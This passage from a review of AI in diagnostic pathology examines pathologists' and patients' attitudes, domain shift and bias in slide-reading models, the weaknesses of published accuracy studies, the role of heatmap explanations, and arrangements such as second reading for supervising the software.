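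In Poland, 83.3% of respondents who had used AI thought the doctor would be liable for legal problems it caused, while 55.6% of those who had not used it thought the developer would be. Users may have learned that they were still answerable for the diagnosis, or people who already accept responsibility may be more willing to try the software. There were only about 27 users, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the gap exists elsewhere, some pathologists who have not used AI expect more protection from the vendor than users do.

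### Fear of replacement and forecasts of adoption

In a 2019 survey by Sarwar and colleagues, 19.7% of respondents were concerned or extremely concerned that AI would displace human jobs, while 42.4% thought it would create new positions and improve their prospects. The researchers acknowledge that questions such as "Are you concerned that AI will eventually replace pathologists" measure emotions and may steer the answer.

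Fear of job loss cannot explain most of the reluctance to let AI decide. Even if all of the 19.7% who feared displacement also wanted diagnosis to stay mainly human, more than half of the 48.3% who wanted this were not particularly worried about their jobs. The true overlap is probably smaller. These figures don't rule out professional self-interest, since people can want to keep the interesting part of their work without expecting to lose their jobs.

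Later figures look lower, but they come from different questions. Polesie and colleagues asked for a prediction, and 6.0% of respondents expected AI to replace the human pathologist in the foreseeable future. In the same survey, 16.2% said that increased use of AI in their field frightened them, so some were frightened without expecting to lose their jobs to it. Syrnioti, Polónia and colleagues (2024) say in a review, *Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology*, that worries about substitution are becoming less frequent. That may be true, but these surveys can't show it, because no one has put the same question to similar people twice. The newest of the four surveys is from August 2024. AI has become far more capable since then, and pathologists may now be more worried, or more impressed.

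Most pathologists expect AI to become part of diagnostic work, whatever they fear about it. About 40% of Sarwar and colleagues' respondents expected this within five years, and another 41% within ten. Berbís, McClintock and colleagues (2023), in *Computational pathology in 2030*, report a Delphi study, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until they agree or clearly won't. Between December 2020 and February 2021, 24 experts reached consensus on 141 of 180 items and agreed that pathologists would routinely use AI by 2030.

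The five-year forecasts have proved too optimistic, at least for the United States, where most practices still do not scan their slides. The Delphi experts' predictions cannot be judged for a few more years, but they may also be too optimistic. The researchers chose these experts for their first-hand experience of AI in pathology, and people who work on a technology tend to expect it soon.

### What pathologists say at more length

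Interviews are better than questionnaires at showing what would change a pathologist's mind. In *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted*, King, Williams and colleagues (2022) first used 101 published documents to develop theories about what would make pathologists adopt AI. They then put these theories to 20 consultant pathologists and five trainees at five NHS organisations in northern England, in interviews averaging nearly an hour, and revised the theories.

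Most interviewees did not mind opaque models so long as someone had tested them properly, though some worried about them. One theory had been that pathologists would need explainable AI, meaning AI whose reasons a person can see. Several interviewees pointed out that pathologists' own judgements can be hard to explain too. A trainee works through a slide layer by layer, while an experienced colleague may recognise the disease at a glance and struggle to say how. Other doctors rarely ask how a pathologist reached a diagnosis. One interviewee said that these doctors like to look at X-rays for themselves but do not look at the slides, and so "we work in a complete black box". A few feared that insisting on explanations would limit what AI could do.

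The comparison with colleagues holds only up to a point. Pathologists trust a colleague's judgement without a full account of how it works, but they know about the colleague's training, have usually seen years of his or her reports, and can argue over a difficult case. An AI would need substitutes for these, and King and colleagues' interviewees wanted two: rigorous evaluation and time to get to know the software. The interviewers asked about the "black box" nature of AI and not directly about explanations, so they may have underestimated the demand for explanations. But Syrnioti and colleagues describe an online experiment that fits the interviews. People's reliance on an AI's advice depended more on whether they generally believed AI to be useful than on what the researchers told them about the algorithm.

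The interviewees wanted to know which slides the developer had trained the software on, and they wanted it tested on ordinary slides, including badly stained ones that researchers often leave out. Some asked for large clinical trials. One was unimpressed by gains in accuracy "to a decimal point" and wanted to know whether they changed what the surgeon did or what happened to the patient. They then wanted each department to test the software on its own cases, and each pathologist to try it out before relying on it. Several thought that the push for AI should come from within the department, and one warned that "a blanket introduction from on high" would make people suspicious.

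The pathologists' preferred form of supervision depended on the AI's task. They had few worries about AI that counts things. They also generally liked AI that marks suspicious areas on a slide, but some worried that they might look less carefully at the rest of the slide and miss something small. For this reason they preferred second reading, where the pathologist examines the case first and the AI then checks it. This would improve accuracy but lose most of the time savings. They thought kidney and breast tumours were usually easy to spot but prostate cancers often were not, so second reading would help more with prostate cases.

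Many also wanted reading on request, with the AI running only when they called for it. One imagined using it for a difficult kidney tumour after narrowing down the possibilities. They saw little need for it in most cases, and they doubted that an AI running automatically would take account of the patient's history or the quality of the sample. One wondered whether the AI would report a section containing only part of a lymph node as negative because it had found nothing there. Most would still accept automatic AI for some purposes, such as ordering extra stains before the pathologist opens the case. Many of them wanted to begin with reading on request and move on once they knew the software.

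The pathologists did not reject letting AI declare some slides negative without anyone looking at them, and they found this most acceptable in national screening programmes. One said that in cervical screening every sample is of the same kind and there are only about nine possible results. The AI would have to be at least as good as a pathologist. Some general pathologists objected that an AI that took the simple cases would leave them with only hard ones all day.

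Pathologists can accept the idea of diagnostic AI and still be unwilling to sign out its results without checking them. One interviewee compared it to having a trainee report a case and then "just signing it out. I would never do it," even if the trainee were about to become a consultant. King and colleagues conclude that pathologists whose names appear on reports of AI-screened cases would very probably look at the slides anyway, which would eliminate the time savings. Better accuracy alone would not solve this, because the objection is about responsibility. Some interviewees wanted the liability rules changed, but most thought liability should stay with the pathologist.

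Dutch interviews found similarly mixed views. According to King and colleagues, pathologists in an earlier study were cautiously positive about AI for simple and repetitive tasks but did not think every subspecialty would need it. Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine*, interviewed radiologists and pathologists and recommend a "healthy skepticism". They want hospitals to ask whether AI is the right way to solve their problems, which is a separate question from its accuracy.

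The main weakness of King and colleagues' study is that none of the interviewees had experience of AI. They had to imagine the product and how they would use it, and the researchers acknowledge that real use might have changed their answers.

### Pathologists who have used it

Of the 85 Chinese pathologists who had used AI, 57.6% had come across inaccurate diagnoses and over 90% checked its results, yet 97.6% found it helpful. Their checking may explain why the errors did not put them off.

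Ye and colleagues' data give only limited support to their finding that pathologists who had never used AI were more willing to use it than those who had. They suggest that real products had disappointed users. On a five-point scale, users' willingness averaged 4.02 and non-users' 3.93, a difference that could easily be chance. Non-users were more willing only after the researchers adjusted for how much people knew about AI and how favourably they saw it, which gave non-users about 2.5 times the odds of being willing (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.6).

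Users scored higher on both knowledge and attitude, so the adjustment compares a typical user with a non-user who is unusually knowledgeable and positive about AI. It is unsurprising that such a person is keen to try it. If using AI taught people about it and improved their opinion of it, the adjustment also removes these good effects of experience but keeps the bad ones. The finding therefore doesn't show that experience makes pathologists less willing overall, though some users may well have been disappointed. A survey taken at one moment also can't separate the effects of using AI from people's reasons for trying it.

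Following pathologists as they start using AI would give better evidence. A small study, Articulate Pro, did this at three English hospitals that introduced Paige Prostate, software that flags suspicious prostate biopsies and suggests Gleason grades. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, surveyed the participating pathologists at the end. Eight of the 11 replied, and each had reported at least 50 biopsies with the AI. All eight felt confident using it and would use it if it were available to them, and seven would use it for every case. At least two of the hospitals have since adopted AI for routine prostate diagnosis.

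The eight were more divided about grading. Six said the AI's grades matched their own opinion in most cases, but three were concerned that it might influence their grading, three were not, and two were neutral. They could overlook a gradual influence, since most seem to have overlooked a large change in how often they requested immunohistochemistry. Only one thought the AI might reduce these requests, and six were neutral, but the share of cases with such requests had fallen from 39% to 24% at one hospital and by nearly half at the other two.

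They may also have been too confident about negative results. They ranked supporting a benign diagnosis when it flagged nothing as the AI's most useful function, and all eight agreed that it did not generally miss suspicious areas. But Browning and colleagues point out that its negative predictive value during second reading was only 77% at one hospital and 83% at another. Nine of the 11 misses were small areas that looked suspicious but were not clearly cancer, a category on which pathologists often disagree. The results improved when the pathologists had the AI available throughout. The low figures also partly reflect how common cancer was in these biopsies, and they come from just 54 unflagged cases.

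Experienced users can be very positive, but these eight were specialists with an interest in AI who had volunteered to work with it. Paige, the vendor, helped design the study and write the paper but did not help analyse the data. A general pathologist whose hospital requires them to use the same software would probably be less enthusiastic.

### Whether age, sex or workplace predicts caution

The surveys did not find that older pathologists were more cautious about AI. Polesie and colleagues found no effect of age on attitudes, and in China neither age nor years of experience made a difference to willingness to use AI. In the survey by Sarwar and colleagues, respondents over 40 were more optimistic than younger ones that AI would reduce errors, probably because more of them were men.

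Men were more favourable towards AI than women in two of the surveys. In the 2019 survey, the distributions of men's and women's answers about integrating AI differed by up to 26 percentage points. In the skin survey the difference was real but small, about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale for whether AI would improve their field. Ye and colleagues found no difference between men and women.

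Survey findings differ on how pathologists' attitudes to AI vary by workplace. Sarwar and colleagues found academic pathologists more optimistic than those in community practice, by at most 14 points. They call this difference highly significant, but by the standard formula, groups of about 100 and 340 people would need to differ by roughly 15 points to reach even the usual 5% threshold. In the skin survey, fear of AI was almost equally common in university hospitals (16.7%) and elsewhere (15.8%). Ye and colleagues report much lower willingness in China's large tertiary hospitals than in primary hospitals, but only ten of their respondents worked in primary hospitals or below.

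Familiarity with AI predicts attitudes more consistently. Pathologists who had used AI on skin slides were generally more positive than those who had not, and in China people who said they knew more about AI were more willing to use it. Learning about AI may win people over, or enthusiasts may simply read more about it. Money also matters. In *Pathologists' user experience in the era of digital pathology* (Sughayer, Souan and Tadros, 2025), a survey of 40 Jordanian pathologists, 77.8% of those without slide scanners wanted one if funds were available.

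The common belief that pathologists are warier of AI than radiologists rests on poor evidence. Ye and colleagues say there are more concerns about AI in pathology, but the study they cite surveyed speech-language pathologists, who treat speech disorders and do not read slides. Syrnioti and colleagues cite a survey of doctors in which pathologists were more receptive to AI in their daily work than radiologists, psychiatrists or surgeons.

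### What patients want

Patients seem to draw the line in much the same place. Browning, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, surveyed 130 members of British prostate cancer support groups. Of these, 94% were comfortable with AI helping to interpret their biopsy if a pathologist remained responsible for the report, and only 9% wanted people to do everything. But just 23% would be comfortable with a benign result from AI that no pathologist had checked, even if the pathologist was confident in the AI. Five of nine doctors and nurses who treat such patients would accept such a result.

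Most of these men had probably already been diagnosed with cancer, and men with benign biopsies might answer differently. A broader survey of the British public by Lewis and colleagues (2025) also found high but conditional support for AI in pathology, though women had more reservations than men. Few respondents had known that pathologists might use AI.

Only 26% of the prostate patients wanted to decide whether the pathologist used AI on their biopsy, and 80% thought this was the pathologist's responsibility.

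## Errors, weak evidence and unexplained outputs as grounds for distrust

Several of the English pathologists King and colleagues interviewed wanted to know which slides a developer had trained its software on, and whether anyone had tried it on badly stained ones. They had good reason to ask, because models that read slides have often done worse outside the hospitals that supplied their training data, and many published tests could not have detected the problem. Some pathologists also make the separate, weaker objection that the software gives no reasons for its answers.

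### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

The differences in section thickness, stain and scanner that cause domain shift can also indicate where a slide came from. Stain shade drifts even within a laboratory. *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology* (Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues, 2022) mentions earlier work in which slides stained on different days varied considerably more than slides stained on the same day. A model may learn to rely on the differences between laboratories, because training strengthens any pattern that predicts the label.

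Suppose a developer collects 500 slides from a cancer centre, 90% of them with cancer, and 500 from a general hospital, 10% of them with cancer. A model that had learned only to tell the two hospitals' stains apart, and called every slide from the cancer centre malignant and every slide from the general hospital benign, would be right 90% of the time. It would be useless at a third hospital, but testing it on more slides from the same two hospitals would not reveal this, because it would still score 90%.

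Diagnostic models learn features of the laboratory as well as features of the disease. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, tried to isolate the scanner's effect, using 200 breast cancers and four scanners. The models had to find dividing cells and were graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cells and false detections. They averaged 0.683 on images from the scanner they had trained on and 0.325 on images from a different scanner.

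Jarkman and colleagues' study gives mixed evidence that pathology AI performs worse at new hospitals, although reviewers often cite it as proof. The researchers took a model that finds breast cancer in lymph nodes, trained on slides from five centres, and tested it at Linköping in Sweden. They began with sentinel nodes, the first nodes that drain a tumour and the kind on which the model had been trained. The area under the curve fell from 0.969 to 0.929, a difference that could easily be chance in a test this small. The difference disappeared when the researchers excluded lobular cancers, a subtype nearly three times as common in the Swedish test data as in the original test set. The drop may therefore have occurred because the model had been trained on few lobular cancers, and the Swedish stains and scanners may have mattered little.

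The model did much worse on nodes from axillary dissections, in which the surgeon removes as many nodes as possible from the armpit. Its score for finding separate deposits of cancer at fixed rates of false alarm fell from 0.838 to 0.503. On 259 slides without cancer, it made 9,088 false detections, about 35 per slide. Some were on dead fat and reactions to foreign material, which are common after earlier surgery. A pathologist would hardly consider these nodes a new task, since they come from the same armpit in the same group of patients.

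Retraining with Swedish slides cut the false detections to 1.3 per slide. On a final test of 68 slides, the retrained model missed no slide with cancer and found a small deposit that the hospital had originally reported as negative. But it also called 18 of 43 cancer-free slides positive. Retraining can repair a model, but a hospital needs labelled slides and specialist staff, and the repair may be incomplete.

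### Whether foundation models have solved it

That model dates from before foundation models, which train on far more slides and might be expected to learn what tissue looks like regardless of who stained it. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them. A foundation model turns each patch of a slide into a long list of numbers, and patches that look alike to the model get similar lists. The researchers took 2,000 patches from a public American collection, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar numbers. They then counted how many of these neighbours showed the same type of cancer and how many came from the same centre, and divided one total by the other:

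robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre

If 30 of a typical patch's neighbours share its cancer type and 40 come from the same centre, the index is 0.75, which means the model has grouped its patches more by centre than by cancer type.

Nine of the ten models scored below 1, and the best, Virchow2, scored 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor's 0.84, so newer models are not always more robust. From the numbers Phikon-v2 produced, a simple classifier could identify the centre 99.3% of the time but the type of cancer only 83% of the time.

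A model can carry information about the hospital without a finished product relying on it, because the developer may train a cancer detector that ignores that information. But de Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a basic classifier that labels each patch by its nearest neighbours, looking at the neighbours that made it confuse one cancer with another. With Phikon-v2, the closest of these came from the same centre as the patch more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. At least in this simple set-up, the laboratory's traces were causing wrong answers.

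Later tests had similar results. Kömen and colleagues compared 20 foundation models on PathoROB, a benchmark of slides from 34 medical centres. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), none was fully robust, though models with more training data tended to do better. Kömen and colleagues also combined two standard remedies, recolouring every image to a common shade and adjusting the model's numbers to remove differences between hospitals. Accuracy still dropped from one centre to another. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), by Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues at the Korean company Lunit, found that scanners still affected foundation models and proposed a change to the last stage of training to reduce the effect.

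In 2026 researchers moved on to retraining the foundation models. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a recipe that made ten models more robust without making them worse at other tasks. One of the retrained models, Mascaret, ranked first on PathoROB among publicly available models. In November, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduced SPECTRA, which trains a model to give similar numbers to matching pieces of tissue that have gone through different scanners and stains. Matching matters because hospitals also differ in their patients. A cancer centre sees more advanced tumours, for example, so a method that removed every difference between hospitals could also remove some information about the disease. When the tissue is the same, most of the difference between two images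 must come from the laboratory.

The people who devised the remedies produced both sets of results, and a better benchmark score does not necessarily mean better diagnosis. Domain shift therefore remains a strong reason to distrust a product in a laboratory where nobody has tested it, but a poor reason to reject AI in general, because laboratories can measure the problem and developers are getting better at reducing it.

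### Unequal accuracy between groups of patients

A model can also do well on average but badly for some patients. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* summarises a 2024 study by Vaidya and colleagues, who trained models on two public collections of slides, mostly from white patients, and tested the models on more than 4,300 patients. The models classified white patients' tumours correctly more often than Black patients'. The gap was 3.7% for subtypes of breast cancer, 10.9% for subtypes of lung cancer and 16% for a mutation in brain tumours. Giving more weight to under-represented patients during training barely helped. Switching to foundation models narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

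More recent models have the problem too. Caruso, in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, describes a Harvard study from December 2025 that tested four models on 20 types of cancer. Accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. Small training samples explained some of this, but gaps sometimes remained when the groups were the same size. The researchers think the models detected signs of a patient's group in the tissue, including the effects of mutations more common in some populations, and used them to identify the type of cancer. A pathologist cannot normally tell a patient's race from a slide, so would not know to look for this mistake.

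The Harvard team then trained the models to emphasise differences between cancers and play down differences between groups of patients, which cut the disparities by around 88%. The result is impressive if it holds in other hospitals, which the team is now investigating.

Neither account compares the models with pathologists reading the same patients' slides, so pathologists' accuracy may differ between patient groups too. The hospital may also explain part of the difference. If most of the Black patients in a collection came from two hospitals with unusual stains, a model that performed poorly on those stains would look racially biased, and it would still be less accurate for those patients. Buyers can seldom check for such differences. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) cites a review of medical devices authorised over a decade, in which the demographic make-up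 of the training data was disclosed for fewer than 30%.

### What the published accuracy figures are worth

McGenity, Clarke and colleagues (2024) give the broadest estimate of these models' accuracy in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology: a systematic review and meta-analysis*. They found 100 studies covering more than 152,000 whole-slide images and could pool the results of 48. Mean sensitivity was 96.3% and mean specificity 93.3%. A model with that accuracy, given 1,000 slides of which 100 contained cancer, would miss about four cancers and raise about 60 false alarms. A plain average of the pooled results is lower, at roughly 92% and 89%, because a few models performed poorly.

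The reviewers also found that 99 of the 100 studies had at least one area with a high or unclear risk of bias, or doubts about whether the results applied to practice. The problem is less serious than that figure suggests, because "unclear" often means only that the researchers left out details. For example, none of the 48 pooled studies had a high risk of bias in its reference standard, but a third described the standard too vaguely for the reviewers to judge the risk.

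The choice of patients was a more serious weakness, with a high or unclear risk in 42 of the 48 studies. Researchers often did not select cases at random or in sequence, or did not say how they chose them. Some tested the model only on slides from their own source, or did not make clear whether they had used the same material for both training and testing. Test sets were also small, with a median of 113 slides among the studies that reported their size.

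Models that researchers had tested on outside slides had a higher mean sensitivity (95% against 91%) and specificity (92% against 87%) than the rest. Models would not normally do better on outside slides, so the difference probably arises because teams that run outside tests build better models. McGenity and colleagues also warn that the only raw figures available were often from the internal test.

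Their search ended in June 2022, so the averages are weak evidence about the products on sale in 2026. The weaknesses in study design still matter, however, because a retrospective test on stored slides can overstate a new model's accuracy as easily as an old one's. Researchers may discard folded, blurred or faded slides that a working laboratory would have to report. They may also leave out borderline cases because nobody can agree on the label. Suppose a model is right on 98% of clear slides and 70% of borderline ones. Its accuracy would be 98% in a test that used only clear slides, but 92.4% in a laboratory where one slide in five is borderline, and the extra errors would affect the patients who were already hardest to diagnose.

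An example from eye medicine shows how much image quality might matter. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* mentions software for diabetic eye disease that had 87% sensitivity in validation. In public clinics in northern India, its sensitivity was 60–80% and its specificity fell as low as 14%, partly because the cameras there took poorer pictures.

### CAMELYON16 and the clock

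Comparisons between AI and pathologists also depend on the pathologists' working conditions. The best-known case is CAMELYON16, the contest to find breast cancer in lymph nodes. Its test set had 129 slides, 49 of them with cancer. The organisers gave 11 pathologists about two hours to read the whole set, or less than a minute per slide, and gave another pathologist no time limit.

| Reader | Time for 129 slides | Area under the curve |
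|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm | Not recorded | 0.994 |
| Five best algorithms, average | Not recorded | 0.960 |
| One pathologist without a time limit | About 30 hours | 0.966 |
| Eleven pathologists with a time limit, average | About 2 hours | 0.810 |

The pathologists working under a time limit found 62.8% of the slides with cancer, compared with 93.8% for the one who had no limit and took 30 hours. The time limit therefore accounts for much of the gap between people and software. The best algorithm did slightly better than the pathologist with no limit, but the difference could be due to chance, and the five best algorithms did about as well as that pathologist on average.

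Neither pace resembles ordinary work. No department can spend 14 minutes on every lymph-node slide, so the slow reading overstates the accuracy patients get. But the organisers also withheld the extra stains that Dutch laboratories must use on apparently negative nodes, which would have caught many of the small deposits the hurried readers missed. The test set also contained unusually many of these deposits, which made it harder than routine work for everyone.

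The contest provided reasonable evidence that the best software could detect tiny deposits of cancer better than pathologists working under time pressure, but much weaker evidence of how the software would perform elsewhere. The test slides came from the same two Dutch hospitals as the training slides, and the headline figure came from the best of 32 entries, some of which did little better than guessing. The organisers also noted that the algorithms might not recognise another disease in the node, such as lymphoma, because they had been trained only to distinguish breast cancer from normal tissue.

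### Running the AI where nobody sees it

A silent trial avoids several of these problems. The AI reads live cases, but nobody treating the patients sees its output, which researchers later compare with the final diagnosis or laboratory result. The researchers cannot leave out badly stained slides, because the AI has to read whatever the laboratory produces during the trial.

Campanella and colleagues explain how their STEP software runs such a trial. At set intervals it searches the hospital's records for eligible cases, sends each new slide to a fixed version of the model, and stores the result, to which it can attach later findings. It also records failures such as missing slides, program crashes and predictions that came too late to be useful. Tests on stored slides cannot reveal these failures. A model may also depend on archived information that was not yet available when the doctor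 needed an answer.

Silent trials are still very rare in this field. Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 across medicine in 16 countries, but they could identify only one that tested a model reading ordinary H&E slides. It was their own trial of EAGLE, a model that predicts a lung-cancer mutation. The STEP paper gives no new accuracy figures for EAGLE.

A hospital that can't run a silent trial can still test a product on its own recent cases, as King and colleagues' interviewees wanted. If the AI finds all of 50 local cancers, its true miss rate could be as high as about 6%, by the usual 95% standard. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 cancers with no misses, and checking each group of patients separately takes far more. Small tests are better at exposing gross failures, such as the 35 false detections per slide found in Linköping using slides from 24 patients.

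The hospital would have to repeat the test after changing its scanner or stain. Neither kind of test measures whether pathologists read slides better with the AI's output, which requires a trial in which they can see it.

### What a heatmap shows

Many tools come with a heatmap, a colour overlay marking the areas of the slide that counted most towards the result. Some heatmaps display the weight the model gives each patch of the image when it combines the patches into one result. Others show how strongly the result would respond to a small change in each part of the image.

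On the prostate biopsy with six odd-looking glands, a heatmap might mark those glands in red. The pathologist then knows where to look and can judge the glands independently. If the red falls on a pen mark or a fold in the tissue, the pathologist knows to ignore the result. These benefits may be most of what a pathologist needs from a cancer detector.

But the map does not show which feature of the glands led the model to flag them. It could be the shape of the nuclei or a bluish tint that happened to accompany cancer in the training slides. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of more than 100 studies, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) add that different methods routinely highlight different parts of the same slide. Heatmaps may also change with the scanner and stain, so they can have the same fault that a pathologist might hope to detect in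 the model by using them.

Researchers can test whether a highlighted area matters by hiding it and running the model again. If the cancer score hardly changes, the heatmap was misleading. But covering the area with a black square may itself change the score, because the square is unlike any tissue the model was trained on. Innani and colleagues recommend blurring the area or filling it with neighbouring tissue instead. They also treat whether the area affected the output and whether it makes sense to a pathologist as separate questions, which a convincing heatmap tends to obscure. A model might rely on the slide's edge, or a heatmap might highlight glands that look relevant to a pathologist but had no effect on the result.

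Heatmaps are least helpful where a pathologist most needs to check the AI. When the model calls a slide benign, there may be nothing to highlight, so a missed cancer looks the same on the map as healthy tissue. When the model predicts a mutation, the map may mark a patch of tumour, but the pathologist cannot see the mutation there.

### Whether pathologists need explanations

El-Khoury and Zaatari argue for explanations mainly on grounds of responsibility. If nobody understands how a model reached a wrong diagnosis, it is hard to decide who is to blame. They consider a future in which the patient's own doctor uses the AI without a pathologist, and they doubt that a doctor with no training in pathology could challenge its answer. Explanations might also reveal, before anyone is harmed, that a model relies on the hospital's staining rather than on signs of disease, which an accuracy score from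 the same hospital would not show.

The reply to concerns about unexplained outputs is that good test results are enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it worked, and they were right to, because it plainly worked. Some of King and colleagues' interviewees said that pathologists are black boxes too. Innani and colleagues report that 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology took a similar view of AI that predicts molecular changes or response to treatment. They called sound reference labels, performance and reliability in new settings essential, but explainability only recommended. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues go further and argue that current methods of explaining AI outputs give false hope when doctors use them to judge a decision about one patient.

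Innani and colleagues think explanations are not always necessary but do a lot to build trust, especially when a tool is new, the decision is serious or a regulator is reviewing the tool. They would accept simple heatmaps for low-risk uses such as pre-screening slides, but for high-risk uses they want several explanation methods, tested at several hospitals.

This request is reasonable, but by their own account only a few studies have checked whether explanations reflect what the model does, make sense to pathologists and hold up at other hospitals. The more faithful explanation methods can take hours per slide. Foundation models have made explanation harder, since those that process a whole slide at once can be more opaque than earlier designs. Models that write in ordinary language can describe the tissue fluently, but the description may not give the actual reason for the prediction.

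The disagreement depends largely on how good the testing is. The aspirin argument holds for a model that has done well in many laboratories, on ordinary slides and in every large group of patients. Few models have such a record, and pathologists are right to want something more from the rest, but an explanation that has not itself been tested cannot replace the missing evidence. A persuasive heatmap might even make a pathologist more confident in a wrong answer. Lack of explanation is therefore a weaker ground for distrust than lack of evidence, and a hospital with limited time would do better to use it to test the AI on the hospital's own cases.

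Innani and colleagues discuss a technique that may help in daily work, though it doesn't explain the model's outputs. Software can measure how much a new slide differs from the labelled examples the model learned from, and warn the pathologist when none of them is similar. In Linköping, such a warning might have appeared on nodes full of dead fat. Each hospital would have to set the threshold for its own scanner and stain, because the wrong setting could make the software flag every slide from a new laboratory or none of them.

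## Supervision in which a pathologist reads every case

A hospital that has tested an AI on its own slides still has to decide when its pathologists will see the AI's results. If a pathologist reads every case, the hospital has four options. They differ in which slides the AI processes, whether the pathologist makes a diagnosis before seeing its results, and how much work a disagreement creates.

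| | What the AI receives | When the pathologist sees its output | If they disagree | Errors it can catch | Effect on the pathologist's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reading | Every slide of the chosen type | After recording a diagnosis | Another look, an extra stain or a colleague's opinion before sign-out | Oversights and doubtful grades, even when the pathologist felt sure | Adds work |
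| Concurrent reading | Every slide of the chosen type | While reading | The pathologist decides on the spot | Oversights, if the pathologist looks at what the AI marked | May save some |
| Reading on request | Slides the pathologist selects | After asking for it | The pathologist weighs it with the other evidence | Only errors in cases the pathologist doubts | Adds a little, but may avoid a stain |
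| Pre-sorting | Every slide, before anyone reads | As a label or a place in the queue | The pathologist reads the case anyway and overrules the label | Few, as it mainly prevents delays | Little change in reading, less waiting |

The pathologist makes the final decision in all four. Juan Retamero, a pathologist at Paige, told CAP TODAY that if the AI's answer provokes a strong negative reaction, the AI is probably wrong, but that is not always good advice. In the same article, Liron Pantanowitz described a test of prostate software from the Israeli company Ibex in which the AI and pathologists disagreed about 30 slides. Colleagues and experts reviewed the slides and found that the AI was right about all 30. Pantanowitz advises Ibex and this was only one test, but it is a good reason to settle disagreements by ordering a stain or asking a colleague.

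### Second reading

Second reading is the easiest arrangement to study because it leaves a record of what the pathologist thought before seeing the AI's output. For example, in the reader study from *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system*, pathologists put each stomach biopsy into one of five groups and then immediately classified it again with the AI's help, so any change came from the AI or from looking a second time.

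A hospital also needs rules for when the pathologist and the AI disagree. In Articulate Pro, the evaluation of Paige Prostate at three English hospitals, pathologists opened the AI's results only after they had finished the case, including any stains or second opinions, and locked their report in the study's database. If they disagreed with the AI about whether the man had cancer or a suspicious area, or about the highest grade in the case, they had to order a stain or consult a colleague before sign-out. The researchers made an exception for disagreements between the two highest grades, which rarely affect treatment.

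An invented example shows what this could achieve. Suppose 1,000 men have prostate biopsies and 500 of them have cancer. The pathologists miss 20 of the cancers (4%) and raise no false alarms. The AI misses 25 (5%) and flags 50 of the cancer-free cases (10%). Whenever they disagree, a review with extra stains gives the right answer.

If the AI is no more likely to miss the 20 cancers the pathologists missed than any others, it misses one of them and the reviews recover 19. But tiny deposits and damaged tissue may be difficult for both people and software. If the AI misses 15 of the 20, the reviews recover only five, even though the AI still misses 25 cancers altogether and its sensitivity remains 95%.

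| | Largely different misses | Largely shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the pathologists miss | 20 | 20 |
| Cancers the AI misses | 25 | 25 |
| Cancers both miss | 1 | 15 |
| Cancers recovered | 19 | 5 |
| Reviews caused by false alarms | 50 | 50 |
| Reviews of cancers the pathologists found but the AI did not | 24 | 10 |
| Total reviews | 93 | 65 |

The general formula is:

cancers recovered = cancers × pathologists' miss rate × (1 − AI's miss rate on the cancers they miss)

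An ordinary accuracy test measures the AI's miss rate on all cancers, so it cannot supply the last term. Researchers would have to test the AI specifically on cancers that pathologists had overlooked.

The time that second reading takes also depends on how many misses the pathologist and the AI share. If it takes a minute to open the AI's output for each case and ten minutes to review a disagreement, second reading adds about 32 hours of work when the misses are largely different, or 1.7 hours per recovered cancer. When they are largely shared, it adds about 28 hours, or 5.5 hours per recovered cancer.

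The assumed false-alarm rate may also be too low. During second reading at two of the English hospitals, Browning and colleagues found that the AI flagged something in 23% and 41% of the cases without cancer or a suspicious area. In the example, those rates would produce about 115 to 205 false alarms instead of 50. The rates are high partly because a single flag anywhere in a case counts. If a man has 12 benign slides and the AI wrongly flags 2% of such slides at random, it will flag at least one of his 22% of the time. That part of the study included few benign cases, however, so the 23% and 41% figures are imprecise.

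### What the AI changed in second reading

The main simulated study of Paige Prostate found large gains in accuracy. In *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* (2023), 18 pathologists, only two of them specialists in this area, judged 610 slides with and without the AI. According to the review *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, their sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6% with the AI, so they missed about 70% fewer cancerous slides. Retamero told CAP TODAY that they also raised slightly fewer false alarms, and that they put off a decision less often on plainly malignant slides and more often on cancers they would otherwise have called benign.

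An earlier study of a prototype gave similar results. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* reports that pathologists' sensitivity rose from 74% to 90% on 232 slides. But in 2021 NICE, which assesses medical technology for the NHS, rated the evidence for the product as low to moderate and asked for British studies.

These simulations probably overstate how many patients would benefit. A pathologist who misses cancer on one slide may find it on another from the same man, or may order a stain that shows whether cancer is present. In a hospital, pathologists would therefore have caught many of the simulated misses before issuing a report.

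Articulate Pro provides a more realistic test, at least for specialists. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) announced the results in July, two months after Browning and colleagues published them. The study covered 1,613 cases, and pathologists reported 1,049 of them with the AI. In the 386 cases of the main second-reading phase, disagreements led to 142 compulsory reviews, and the pathologists chose to carry out another 16.

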